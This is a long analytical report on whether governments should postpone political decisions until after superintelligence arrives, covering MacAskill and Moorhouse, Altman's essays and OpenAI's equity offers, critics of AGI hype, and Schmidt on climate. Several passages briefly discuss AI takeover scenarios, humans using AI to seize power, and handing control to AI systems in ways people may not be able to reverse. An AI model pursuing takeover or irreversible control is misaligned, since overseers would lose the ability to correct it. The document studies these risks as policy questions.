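The separation is less clear when lawmakers must decide whose interests count. A parliament that regulates animal experiments, or one day the treatment of AI systems that may be conscious, takes a position on a question that philosophers have not settled, and so does one that leaves such systems unprotected. Lawmakers who accept the first premise of the shared argument, that they may be badly wrong, have a reason to avoid measures that nobody could later undo, but not a reason to avoid legislating altogether.

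None of the three told legislatures to wait. Yudkowsky came closest to dismissing politics altogether. He complained that worrying about which group would build the first AI gave people an excuse to go back to "screaming about politics", and he wrote that saving humanity meant ignoring a hundred tempting distractions. A reader who followed him would have had no time for ordinary legislation such as a tax bill. This displaces politics more than it postpones it, since he did not argue that a tax bill would be easier or better after the Singularity.

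MacAskill has since found that postponing the question of the good society leaves people without an answer now. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he complained that nobody had a picture of how people should live alongside trillions of AI beings, and said that he, a moral philosopher, had "no clue what that good society looks like." Companies and governments will have to give such beings some legal status as soon as they exist, so they cannot wait for a reflection lasting ten thousand years.

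## MacAskill and Moorhouse: which problems can wait for superintelligence

William MacAskill wanted humanity to take its time over moral philosophy, but in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025) he and his colleague Fin Moorhouse argue in detail against leaving everything except alignment until after the transition to superintelligence. They put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2100 at better than even, and consider it quite possible that one will start in the next ten years. Critics blame this kind of forecast for closing political debate, but MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude from it that people should start work now on a long list of political problems.

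MacAskill and Moorhouse are answering people who agree with them about what is coming but would prepare only for alignment. They call this the "all or nothing" view, and cite Yudkowsky for the idea that outcomes are all or nothing. Others in AI safety have proposed something close to this view. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* treats full or almost full deference to AI systems, including on strategic decisions, as one of the main strategies for handling the risks of AI.

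That view rests partly on the claim that a takeover by misaligned machines would make other problems irrelevant. If so, that is a reason to spend less on those problems, but only near-certainty of takeover is a reason to spend nothing. Suppose a treaty on the use of space would be worthless after a takeover. Somebody who puts the chance of takeover at 70 per cent should value the treaty a third as highly as somebody who puts it at 10 per cent, because it would matter in 30 futures out of 100 instead of 90. Anyone nearly certain of a takeover should presumably be trying to stop people from building superintelligence, which is also a political question that cannot wait.

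MacAskill and Moorhouse concentrate on the other claim, that an aligned superintelligence would solve whatever problems remained.

### A century of change in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse's case depends on how fast technology will advance. They estimate that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the intellectual work that AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times faster. Once AI contributes about as much research effort as humans do, they expect the total to rise sharply, bringing a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten.

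To show what that would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse compress the past century into the decade after 1925. The Manhattan Project begins three months before the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision within twenty-four hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". Since people would not think or hold meetings any faster, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest imagining the century at its normal speed but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

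The problems they expect in such a decade include new weapons, small groups using AI to seize power, races to claim resources in space, mass persuasion by machines, and the treatment of digital minds that may be conscious. They call these "grand challenges" and point out that many are not about AI, just as most troubles of the Industrial Revolution were not about steam engines.

### What can wait

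MacAskill and Moorhouse think waiting is often right. For example, if AI is about to speed up drug discovery dramatically, paying chemists to search for drug candidates by hand has limited value, because their findings will matter only until AI can do better.

This argument works well for the search for drug candidates. It leaves out patients who fall ill before superintelligence arrives, for whom that interval may be all that matters. It also doesn't apply to all of drug development, which MacAskill and Moorhouse expect to speed up less than mathematics because it depends on slow experiments. A health ministry that accepted their forecast might cut its search budget and spend the money on capacity for clinical trials, which will still be slow when many more candidates need testing.

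MacAskill and Moorhouse would also mostly leave nanotechnology and technology for reshaping people's preferences for later, because both will probably come late in the explosion, when better help is available. They would still like a few people to develop expertise in each. Nordmann reached a similar conclusion about molecular manufacturing because he found the forecasts implausible. MacAskill and Moorhouse find them credible and still think most of the work can wait.

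### When waiting fails

Some problems will arrive before any machine can solve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that people hungry for power could use AI of intermediate ability to take complete control of a country or an AI company. Those people would then own a later superintelligence, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come sooner than a takeover by the machines, because AI systems can seize power more easily with help from people who already have some. AI may also disrupt public reasoning before anyone can use it to repair the damage.

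People can sometimes delay the problem itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System, at least for a time, so that society can consult superintelligence before deciding how to share out the stars. Postponing the decision this way requires negotiating a rule now. A government that ignored the question would leave the decision to whoever launched first.

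In other cases, the chance to deal with a problem comes well before the problem itself. Governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons that may later affect how large their drone armies become. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, based largely on what senior international civil servants had told them. They noted that the last significant agreement had lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. Its survival shows that a precedent can last for decades when few countries can reach space and there is little to gain there. It is weaker evidence that a treaty would restrain a country that could suddenly mine asteroids. They answer that if a grab for resources plainly broke international law, other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could.

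Institutions also take time to build, even with excellent advice. States may need years to negotiate a treaty, and officials need years to learn enough to judge a machine's advice. Politicians and chief executives typically stay in office for years, so whoever holds power when superintelligence arrives will probably have gained it beforehand. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the American drug regulator as an example of an institution failing to keep up. It held a key meeting on a COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it has to give 15 days' public notice. But a notice period also gives outsiders time to read the evidence and object, so a government that abolished such rules to move faster would reduce public debate.

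Their most original argument is that some agreements are possible only before anyone knows who will build superintelligence first, because afterwards the winner has no reason to offer anything. The United States and China could promise now that whichever of them gets there first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a country would prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of having all of them. Both options yield the same amount on average, so this holds only if the first fifth is worth more to the country than the later ones, as it would be if a fifth already brought safety and enormous wealth. A government that wanted domination for its own sake would take the gamble.

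The bargain would be hard to enforce, because the winner will also have no reason to keep its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that credible commitments would be very hard to make, and hope AI might help. For example, the two countries could build their military and police AIs to obey the treaty and let each other verify that they had done so, but this requires far better tools for checking an AI's aims than anyone has. That technology may arrive only after the incentive to make the bargain has gone.

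The uncertainty about who will win may already be shrinking. In October 2026 Forethought, the research organisation that published the paper, estimated that the United States had about nine times as much AI computing power as China. In November it released a podcast episode on why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. If those estimates are right, the United States has less to gain from insuring itself against defeat than it did when MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote.

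Preparation can also affect how superintelligence helps. Researchers who collect good data on a problem now may get useful AI advice on it months earlier, which could matter a great deal during an intelligence explosion. Civil servants who handle sensitive material often cannot use the best models, but a government could change its purchasing rules before a crisis. Developers decide whether an AI adviser flatters or challenges a politician, whether it will help her serve herself at the public's expense, and who can consult it. If only the heads of a few companies can, the rest of society will find it hard to hold them to account.

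### How a choice closes

Most of these arguments rely on lock-in, which is hard to define. MacAskill points out in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that a society can stay fixed because its rulers never change it, even though they could. He prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which a feature of society becomes locked in at a given time if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. Under this definition, lock-in is a matter of degree, and a locked-in feature may keep changing within a narrower range.

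Rulers have often tried to make their values permanent, and have mostly failed because they died and their successors disagreed. MacAskill thinks AGI could remove that obstacle. A world government could align a system with its constitution, give it control of the police and the army, and store copies in many places. Whenever the working version had learned so much that officials doubted it was still aligned, they could load the original to check it, much as American judges might ask James Madison what he had meant if they could bring him back.

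A government could start making its rule permanent before any of that machinery exists. It might secure itself in power for ten years, use those years to secure another twenty, and use the twenty to secure forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and suspects that somebody could already achieve it. Waiting to act until permanent rule is technically possible could therefore be too late.

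MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably until it settles. The comparison shows that centuries of upheaval do not guarantee more, but it gives no reason to think history is about to settle. He also estimates that this century will resolve about a third of what is now uncertain about the future's value, but he offers no calculation. The case against deferral does not depend on that estimate. A legislature that misses its chance to tax a new kind of wealth and gets no other for forty years has lost a great deal, even if its successors can try again after that.

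### A model of waiting

A small model shows how these considerations trade off. It is this report's own illustration and does not come from MacAskill and Moorhouse. It uses five quantities:

- *q* is the chance of a good decision if people decide now.
- *Q* is the chance of a good decision after the transition.
- *a* is the chance that the transition comes in time to help.
- *s* is the chance that the question is still open when people return to it.
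- *c* is the harm done in the meantime, on a scale where a good decision is worth 1.

If people wait and the question stays open, they decide with better help if the transition has come and with today's abilities if it has not. If the question has closed, they get nothing. Waiting is therefore better when

*s*[*aQ* + (1 − *a*)*q*] − *c* > *q*.

Suppose people have an even chance of deciding well now (*q* = 0.5) and a 90 per cent chance later (*Q* = 0.9), and the transition has an 80 per cent chance of coming in time (*a* = 0.8). The expression in square brackets is then 0.82. If waiting does no harm, it is better when *s* exceeds about 0.61 (0.5 ÷ 0.82). If waiting does a modest harm of 0.1, *s* must exceed about 0.73. So even people who expect much wiser decisions later should not wait unless the question is fairly likely to stay open.

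Problems that arrive early lower *a*. Precedents, slow institutions and expiring bargains lower *s*. Work on better AI advice raises *Q* and may raise *a*. The paper's account of when to wait includes almost nothing that corresponds to *c* for people who are already losing out, such as a clerk who has lost their job.

The case for waiting is stronger if people are bad at judging what their decisions will do. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a reply to his later essays, argues that he gives no evidence that people can predict whether lasting changes will make the future better or worse. Immortal rulers, for instance, might entrench their mistakes or learn from them. If that ignorance lowers *q* to 0.2, the other numbers stay the same, and waiting does no harm, people should wait even when the question has little more than a one in four chance of staying open. This reasoning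 may be right for the distribution of galaxies, but it fits unemployment benefits badly, because legislators can see within a year or two whether the payments reach people.

The most serious omission is that people can revise a decision made now. Suppose they could reopen it after the transition as easily as they could make it for the first time then, and would consider it afresh. The chance of a good outcome from deciding now rises from *q* to *saQ* + (1 − *sa*)*q*. This exceeds the chance from waiting by *q*(1 − *s*) + *c*, which is never negative. An early decision does no worse than waiting if the question stays open, and it helps if the question closes. With *s* at 0.8 and no harm from delay, the chance of a good outcome is about 0.76 from deciding now and about 0.66 from waiting.

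Waiting can still be better if an early decision makes a later one harder. A new tax creates an agency to collect it and groups that depend on the revenue, and amending a bad treaty may be harder than negotiating one from scratch. In the same example, waiting is better if deciding now would cut the chance of reopening the question from 80 per cent to below about 49 per cent. This threshold quantifies Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. It also suggests that a legislature would do better to ask whether it can write a law its successors will be able to undo than to ask whether to act or wait.

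The quantities are also linked. In November 2026 Tom Davidson of Forethought argued that recent evidence for an earlier transition is also evidence for an intelligence explosion. Earlier superintelligence would raise *a*, but an explosion would lower *s* by giving people less time to use the superintelligence's advice before somebody closed the question. So a forecaster who becomes more confident of rapid progress can't tell from that alone whether to wait.

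### Would the later decision be better?

Greater knowledge after the transition may not bring better decisions. In the interview *Will MacAskill on AI causing a "century in a decade"*, Rob Wiblin asked why people should worry if scientific and intellectual progress will reveal what is right. MacAskill answered that people might know what is right and not care. He said anyone can already find out how factory farms treat animals, but most people choose not to. If he is right, *Q* may be far lower than one would expect from the machines' intelligence, because it depends on what the people in charge want.

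MacAskill proposes making early decisions temporary. A legislature unsure about the rights of digital minds could pass a legal framework that expires after two decades, when everyone would start again from scratch. Forethought's essay series *Better Futures* also lists "explicitly temporary commitments" among the ways to keep options open. In a February 2026 interview with Wiblin, MacAskill warned against making today's best guesses permanent, since they may contain errors that nobody can yet see. An expiry date forces a new decision, but if the owners of digital workers grow much richer over the twenty years, they may write the replacement. MacAskill hopes that starting from scratch would instead give the digital minds' advocates a better chance than they would have against an established law.

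Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, goes much further towards deferral. The pseudonymous blogger, who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, wants people eventually to give most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that think hard about ethics and change their minds. The systems would first have to pass tests of alignment, philosophical skill and consistency, and prove themselves on smaller tasks such as running a company. Bentham's Bulldog argues that such systems could be more virtuous and cleverer than people, and fast enough to manage an intelligence explosion.

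Bentham's Bulldog considers the objection that this would disenfranchise humanity, and replies that the present course may disenfranchise far more digital minds, that people could keep control of nearby resources, and that on some views the quality of decisions matters more than who makes them. The essay also compares the handover to representative democracy, in which voters hand power to politicians. But voters can dismiss politicians at the next election. The essay says a full handover would eventually require giving AI systems control of the legal system, and people might have no way to take that control back.

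In *How long is the long reflection?*, also written for Forethought, Torges (2026) doubts that machines could do this work for people. He distinguishes learning, which AI can speed up enormously, from "becoming", which means changing what one values. A machine might correctly tell a vengeful man that after years of reflection he would give up his wish for revenge. He would still want revenge after hearing this, because only the reflection itself would change him. Torges treats the prediction as one more consideration in a choice the man still has to make.

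Torges's distinction helps to sort political questions. How a tax would affect investment is mostly a question of learning, and a legislature might reasonably wait a year for a much better estimate. How much inequality people are willing to accept depends partly on what they value and who they want to be. If Torges is right that changes in values and identity take as long as a human life, superintelligence will not bring the answer much sooner, so people have less to gain by waiting for it.

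### Who decides what can wait

*The Next Decades Will Plausibly Be Completely Insane* calls the paper's core thesis "probably right", though its author is sympathetic to Forethought and hopes to be offered a job there. Critics from science studies would probably accept much of the case for acting early but ask who decided which problems can wait. Genus and Stirling's worry about the closing down of governance applies to lists of urgent questions as well as to predictions, because a list leaves some questions out.

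MacAskill and Moorhouse often write that "we" should prepare, without saying whom they mean. One of their proposals is to give more influence to "responsible actors", meaning politicians and company heads who are competent, humble and committed to the good of all. Researchers could refuse to work for leaders who don't meet this standard, journalists could expose them, and voters and customers could desert them. These are sensible ways to get better rulers, but the public would mainly be choosing who decides and would have little part in setting the agenda. MacAskill and Moorhouse also do not say how to settle disagreements about which leaders are responsible.

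MacAskill and Moorhouse want any new space treaty to require broad international consent before anyone launches a mission beyond the Solar System. They observe that hardly anyone in space law is paying attention to this, and that "perhaps for that reason" governments might accept such a clause without objection. This tactic may work, and the clause would keep a choice open. But if the rule passes because nobody has noticed its importance, it won't have been debated publicly, and countries that later realize what they signed may feel no loyalty to it.

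Other choices on their list would affect everyone as soon as a few people made them. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest three ways to make the explosion more manageable. One is to start it sooner. They reason that if researchers find more of the possible software improvements now, fewer will remain to cause a sudden surge later. A laboratory could act on this reasoning without asking anybody. The other suggestions are for one group of countries to build a lead and use it to slow down, and for governments to require safety tests. The three suggestions do not include a public decision not to build superintelligence at all, which Lazar and Pascal want people to be able to make.

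MacAskill and Moorhouse do put the danger of concentrated power near the top of their concerns, and they want as many people as safely possible to have access to advanced AI. Later work from the same organisation, Forethought, also makes some room for outside scrutiny. *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* begins by proposing an independent body to test the character of AI systems and hold developers to their own published standards. In *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill describes his suggestions as only potential actions that nobody has vetted deeply, which leaves other people room to change the list.

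MacAskill and Moorhouse count sharing the new abundance as a grand challenge but leave it off their list of challenges that deserve preparation now. Their proposals, which they call a partial overview, cover asteroid mining and the property rights of digital people but not taxes or workers' incomes. They never argue that questions about taxes and incomes can wait, so in the terms used for the earlier cases, they have displaced these questions without deferring them.

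MacAskill and Moorhouse's own conditions suggest that the distribution of wealth belongs on the list of problems that cannot wait. A tax takes years to design and pass, and early rules about who owns AI companies may set precedents. The argument for a bargain between the United States and China also applies within a country. An investor who does not know which company will win the race might accept a heavy tax on the winner, but she is likely to fight it once she owns the winner's shares.

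## Altman's "The Gentle Singularity": leaving the social contract for later

MacAskill and Moorhouse left taxes and workers' incomes off their list of urgent problems. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written about both for years, though he has changed his mind about how soon to deal with them. In his June 2025 blog post *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Altman describes life after that point in some detail, though Vinge thought nobody could see beyond it. He predicts that in the 2030s people will still love their families and swim in lakes, while intelligence and energy become "wildly abundant". Scientists might solve high-energy physics one year and begin colonising space the next. He expects this to feel "impressive but manageable", because people soon get used to wonders.

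### Income, work and public control

Altman expects "whole classes of jobs going away", but thinks rapid growth in wealth will let people consider policies that were never realistic before. He says people probably won't adopt a new social contract "all at once", but that gradual changes will add up to something big over a few decades. He doesn't name any new policies or explain what the new contract would contain.

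Altman's forecast implies that the world is still too poor for some of the best policies, though he does not tell legislatures to wait. For example, paying $10,000 a year to each of 250 million adults would cost $2.5 trillion a year, which is a twelfth of a $30 trillion economy but a twenty-fourth of a $60 trillion one. A legislature that rejects the payment today might accept it after the economy has doubled.

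Affordability is a good reason to delay payments to the public but a poor reason to delay deciding on them, because a legislature can set the public's share of future wealth now and pay nothing until the wealth exists. If it waits until then, the owners of the new wealth will have more money to oppose the law.

Altman comes closer to giving advice in a two-step plan, which he introduces as what the best path forward "might be". The first step is to solve alignment, and the second is to make superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". The first step requires a robust guarantee that AI systems will pursue what people collectively want over the long term. Taken literally, the plan would postpone the second step until researchers can give that guarantee, which nobody can give today, while companies go on accumulating the computers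 and customers that produce concentration.

The second step also distributes access to superintelligence but not the income from it, since the subscription fees go to the owners. A clerk who has lost her job to software may get a cheap subscription to it, but she can't charge much for what she does with it, because her former employer and everyone else who might have hired her will have one too.

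Altman does call for an early conversation about how AI systems should behave. He wants users to have a lot of freedom within "broad bounds society has to decide on", and writes that the sooner the world starts discussing those bounds and "collective alignment", the better. He doesn't ask it to discuss who should own the systems, or whether anyone should build superintelligence at all, which Lazar and Pascal wanted the public to decide. On the last question, he reports that the industry is already "building a brain for the world".

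In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes superintelligence seriously but still objects to Altman's essay. He thanks Altman for publishing it but accuses him of trying to convince people that everything will be fine, when by default it won't be. If Mowshowitz is right, the essay's reassuring tone is a problem for safety as well as for incomes, because people who expect a gentle transition have little reason to demand rules for either.

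### What Altman said in 2019 and 2021

Altman once explicitly proposed leaving a question to a future machine. In the spring of 2019, the journalist Connie Loizos asked him on stage how OpenAI planned to make money. Merchant quotes his reply in a 2024 report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. Altman said he had no idea. He said OpenAI had made "a soft promise to investors" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would "ask it to figure out a way to generate an investment return". When the audience laughed, he told them they could laugh, but he really believed it. Levine (2025) gives the same wording in *OpenAI Has a Business Plan*.

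The remark is about a company's profits, and OpenAI did not wait for the machine to work out how to make them. Merchant reports that by late 2024 it was projecting $3.4 billion in annualised revenue, mostly from ordinary business such as selling software to other companies. The investors also gave up less than the joke suggests. They left the method of earning money to the machine, but they had already bought a claim on whatever OpenAI earned, which a public that leaves the division of wealth for later does not have.

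*Moore's Law for Everything* (Altman, 2021) proposed an American Equity Fund, financed by two annual taxes. Companies above a certain size would pay 2.5 per cent of their market value in shares, and landowners would pay 2.5 per cent of the value of their land in dollars. Every citizen over 18 would receive a yearly payment of cash and shares. Altman assumed that American companies, then worth about $50 trillion, and private land, worth about $30 trillion, would both double in value within a decade, less 15 per cent because of the tax. A 2.5 per cent tax on the resulting $136 trillion would raise $3.4 trillion a year, which is roughly the $13,500 he calculated for each of 250 million adults.

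Altman wanted Congress to pass the law early and start small payments "soon", with the full rate taking effect once GDP had grown by 50 per cent. This trigger addresses affordability without postponing the decision. Because government statisticians publish GDP figures, nobody would have to agree on whether AGI had arrived. Altman did not say whether the 50 per cent would include inflation. With 2 per cent real growth and 3 per cent inflation, GDP in current dollars rises by half in about eight years, but real GDP takes about twenty.

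Altman's two essays differ on how fast policy must change. In 2021 he wrote that the world would change so drastically that "an equally drastic change in policy will be needed", and that without it most people would end up worse off. In 2025 he wrote as if gradual changes would be enough, and he did not explain the difference. The 2021 essay called the technological revolution "unstoppable" but also proposed one of the largest new taxes in American history. Believing that a technology is inevitable therefore does not have to make people passive about its consequences.

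### Deep hype

Critics in science studies treat Altman's forecasts as part of a larger pattern, which Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) calls deep hype in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*. Ordinary hype gathers around a product or a breakthrough and fades once people see whether it works. He defines deep hype as long-term overpromising that builds visions of a transformed civilisation out of many uncertainties and places them in an undefined future, so that the promises are "nearly impossible to verify in the present". For example, a firm that promises abundance, unlike one that promises cheaper insulin by next year, sets no date by which it can be proved wrong.

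Belsunces Gonçalves lists nine uncertainties that sustain the excitement. Four concern AGI itself: what the term means, what people would use such a system for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The rest concern its consequences for government, the economy, rivalry between states, human survival and ethics. Technologists fill these gaps with what he calls sociotechnical fictions, imagined machines that seem factual because scientists and engineers describe them. Investors fund attempts to build these machines, and their spending makes the fictions more believable.

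Belsunces Gonçalves draws on public statements by people who promote AGI or warn about it. These include *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI's accounts of its mission, essays by Anthropic's head Dario Amodei and the investor Marc Andreessen, and an interview with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. They also include *Three Observations*, a February 2025 essay in which Altman wrote that life would "go on mostly the same in the short run". He notes that Altman alternates between playing down the effects of AGI and assuring investors of enormous returns.

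His most important claim is that companies present AGI as imminent when they want money and light regulation, and as distant when someone might ask for results, which "allows promoters to avoid short-term accountability". O'Sullivan makes nearly the same argument in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay for the magazine Noema. He writes that forecasters have kept predicting that AGI is five to twenty years away, near enough to justify investment but "far enough away to defer necessary accountability". He thinks reforms begin to look quaint in the meantime, because few people will bother to reorganise workplaces if they expect work itself to disappear.

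In *The Myth of AGI*, published a week before *The Gentle Singularity*, Hanna and Bender (2025) call claims about AGI "a cover for abandoning the current social contract". Among other ideas, they criticize Altman's "universal basic compute", under which everyone would own a small amount of access to an AGI. They mock the assumption that a chance to direct a big computer would meet people's needs. This is a good objection to the second step of Altman's plan, as the clerk's subscription illustrates, but it doesn't apply to his 2021 proposal to pay people in dollars and shares.

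### What selected statements can prove

Reading statements closely is the right way to find out what forecasters promised, and Belsunces Gonçalves shows convincingly that AGI has no agreed meaning and that its promoters benefit from this. But he does not explain how he chose his texts, some of which he found with ChatGPT's help, so he may have selected for grand and vague promises, which are easy to find. He leaves out Altman's 2021 proposal, the statement that fits his theory least well, which specifies a tax rate, who would pay and what would trigger the tax.

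Belsunces Gonçalves's evidence that the predicted date keeps moving back is also weaker than it looks. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI an even chance by 2028. Altman said in 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, Amodei that AGI could come as early as 2026, and Hassabis that it would begin to happen in 2030. These forecasts come from different people who disagree, and some are about different machines. Belsunces Gonçalves would need to show the same person missing a date and then setting a later one. Good and Simon, who expected thinking machines decades too early, are better examples for his argument.

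The theory is also hard to disprove. Belsunces Gonçalves classes both promises of abundance and warnings of extinction as deep hype, and attributes them to cyberlibertarians, people who want free markets and reject democratic regulation of technology. He includes both Yudkowsky, who has called on governments to shut advanced AI down, and Andreessen, who wrote that deaths caused by slowing AI are "a form of murder". If a demand for prohibition and a demand for no rules at all are both evidence of one anti-regulation programme, almost any statement about AI could be counted as evidence for the theory.

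Motives are even harder to judge from published essays. Belsunces Gonçalves compares AGI's promoters to the tobacco companies that manufactured doubt about the harm of smoking. Historians could prove what those companies did because they had internal memos. Merchant offers similar evidence for OpenAI, in emails between its founders, but it is mixed. In 2015 Elon Musk wrote to the others that there was "a lot of value" in having the public root for them. That year Altman wrote to Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. The emails show an interest in publicity and in beating a rival, but they also show Altman saying in private what he says in public. Merchant sees no reason to doubt that Altman was sincere in 2019.

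O'Sullivan is more certain. He writes that diverting attention to superintelligence is "neither accidental nor benign", and cites OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and then gave way to Microsoft and the staff. The episode is strong evidence of who had power over the company, but little evidence of why anyone there predicts superintelligence, since an executive can want profit and also believe the forecast.

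The critics have good evidence of effects on investors. Belsunces Gonçalves reports that in April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, at a valuation of $300 billion, explicitly to fund AGI research. He has much less evidence of effects on legislators and voters. He claims that deep hype narrows political debate and makes resistance seem futile, but he doesn't track any legislation or survey public opinion. When he describes how warnings about AI set off a wave of press coverage in 2023, he places an open letter six days after a Senate hearing on 16 May. The letter was dated 22 March, eight weeks before the hearing, and the error matters because he is explaining what caused the coverage.

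### Which promises have come due

Altman made several forecasts in June 2025 that people can check. He wrote that 2025 had brought agents that do real cognitive work, that 2026 would probably bring systems able to "figure out novel insights", and that 2027 might bring robots that do tasks in the physical world. The forecast for 2026 has come true beyond reasonable dispute, since machines have settled famous open problems in mathematics, while the forecast about robots still has another year to come true.

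The 2021 essay's predictions were even more accurate, and erred mainly by being too cautious. Altman predicted that within five years computer programs would read legal documents and give medical advice, as they now do. He expected them to make scientific discoveries only in the decades after 2031, a timeline that has since shortened.

Some researchers now think AGI exists. That is a serious problem for Belsunces Gonçalves, who writes that AGI works as a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible", and for Hanna and Bender, who say that the term certainly does not refer to any imminent technology. A critic could answer that companies have replaced one goal with another. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Altman was looking beyond superintelligence and had begun, for the first time in more than a decade, to think about "the next thing". But people also choose a new goal when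 they are close to reaching the old one.

The idea of deep hype fits the social promises much better. Altman gave years for agents, insights and robots, but none for the new social contract, which he says people will recognise only when they "look back in a few decades". He also says the cost of intelligence should "eventually" approach that of electricity. Nobody can say in 2026 that he has broken his word about income, because he did not say who would pay, how much, or when.

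### Offers of a share

OpenAI returned to the subject on 6 April 2026 with a policy paper proposing economic reforms that it compared in scale to the New Deal (Fortune, 2026). According to The Decoder, the paper recommends a public wealth fund that would pay the proceeds of AI growth to citizens, higher capital gains taxes on top earners, taxes on companies' AI earnings, and trials of a four-day week at full pay. Ten months earlier, Altman had expected gradual change to be enough, but OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the web page that introduces the paper, warns that "incremental policy updates won't be enough".

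Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* advised readers to be wary of OpenAI's self-interest but found its proposal more visionary than anything governments had produced. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, considered the proposal an advertisement presented as policy, released while the company faced growing competition and prepared to go public.

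The paper commits OpenAI to very little. The company calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and leaves the choice among them to the democratic process. That is proper, since a company cannot enact a capital gains tax. OpenAI itself promised fellowships and research grants of up to $100,000, up to $1 million in credits for using its models, and a series of discussions in Washington. It also invited comments, but had stopped taking them by 9 June, after receiving more than 400. In Lazar and Pascal's terms, this gives the public democratic input without democratic control.

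The most direct argument for holding off came from people who doubt the forecasts. A June commentary in Fortune (2026) objected to new taxes and special programmes for workers displaced by AI. It argued that many of the companies that blamed AI for layoffs had been in financial trouble or had hired too many people in 2021 and 2022, and it recommended repairing ordinary unemployment insurance instead. This is the modest argument from ignorance, used here against a company that believes the forecasts. The recommendation is sensible whoever is right, because unemployment insurance pays laid-off workers without first establishing whether AI was the cause.

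A transfer of shares would commit the companies far more than a policy paper does. On 5 June President Trump said that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund under the proposal, and that Anthropic was not taking part. Stan's *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (2026) noted that the plan had no legal mechanism. Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (2026) reported that by July Altman was suggesting that every leading AI company give 5 per cent. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* put the offer at 1 to 5 per cent and said that OpenAI had been discussing it with White House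 officials for more than a year.

If so, the talks began at about the time Altman published *The Gentle Singularity*. That would mean OpenAI was discussing the question of ownership with officials, not postponing it, while the public read that a new social contract would come gradually.

At a valuation of $850 billion, 5 per cent of OpenAI is worth $42.5 billion, or $170 for each of the 250 million adults in Altman's earlier calculation. They would receive this stake only once, though its value could rise. Under the 2021 plan at its full rate, OpenAI would issue new shares worth 2.5 per cent of the company every year. Citizens would have received about 22 per cent of the company after ten years and about 40 per cent after twenty, which is closer to the half Sanders demands than to the 5 per cent Altman now proposes.

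With a donation, unlike a tax, the company also sets the terms. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit. A government that owned 5 per cent of OpenAI would lose more than $4 billion if a new safety rule cut the company's value by a tenth. Altman saw this danger in 2021, writing that strong leadership would have to balance the public's wish for higher share prices against other concerns, such as human rights and the environment.

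These offers don't bind a company until it signs a contract or Congress passes a law. The companies' plans may make a binding commitment harder. Before OpenAI sells shares to the public, a fairly small group of owners can agree to give some of the company away. Afterwards, its directors would have to justify the gift to everyone who had bought shares at full price.

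## Eric Schmidt on climate: betting that AI will solve the problem

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive and chairman of Google, came closer to advising delay on climate change than Altman did on superintelligence, since Altman never told legislators to wait for it before sharing out its gains. At an AI summit in October 2024, an interviewer asked Schmidt whether companies could meet AI's demand for energy without giving up on climate goals. According to ITPro, Schmidt replied that people would miss the goals anyway, "because we're not organized to do it", and that he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it".

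Schmidt did not think saving energy would be enough. Computing's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt urges AI acceleration, dismisses climate goals* quotes him as saying that AI's needs would swamp such efforts and that "we're not going to get there through conservation". He still expected companies to become more efficient to avoid large power bills. Windows Central's *Former Google CEO says AI firms should build data centers* adds that he thought better batteries and power lines could reduce the damage in the meantime.

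Schmidt gave a more careful version of this argument to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 9 April 2025. In *Transcript* (Iyer, 2025), the committee's Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie, says that nobody can build a broad coalition for more energy without dealing with climate, and asks how AI could help. Schmidt answers that climate change is real, but that the industry needs too much power for the country to cut any source of it. He says AI will discover new materials and new sources of energy, so his "core argument" is to invest now because "the future will be so much cleaner".

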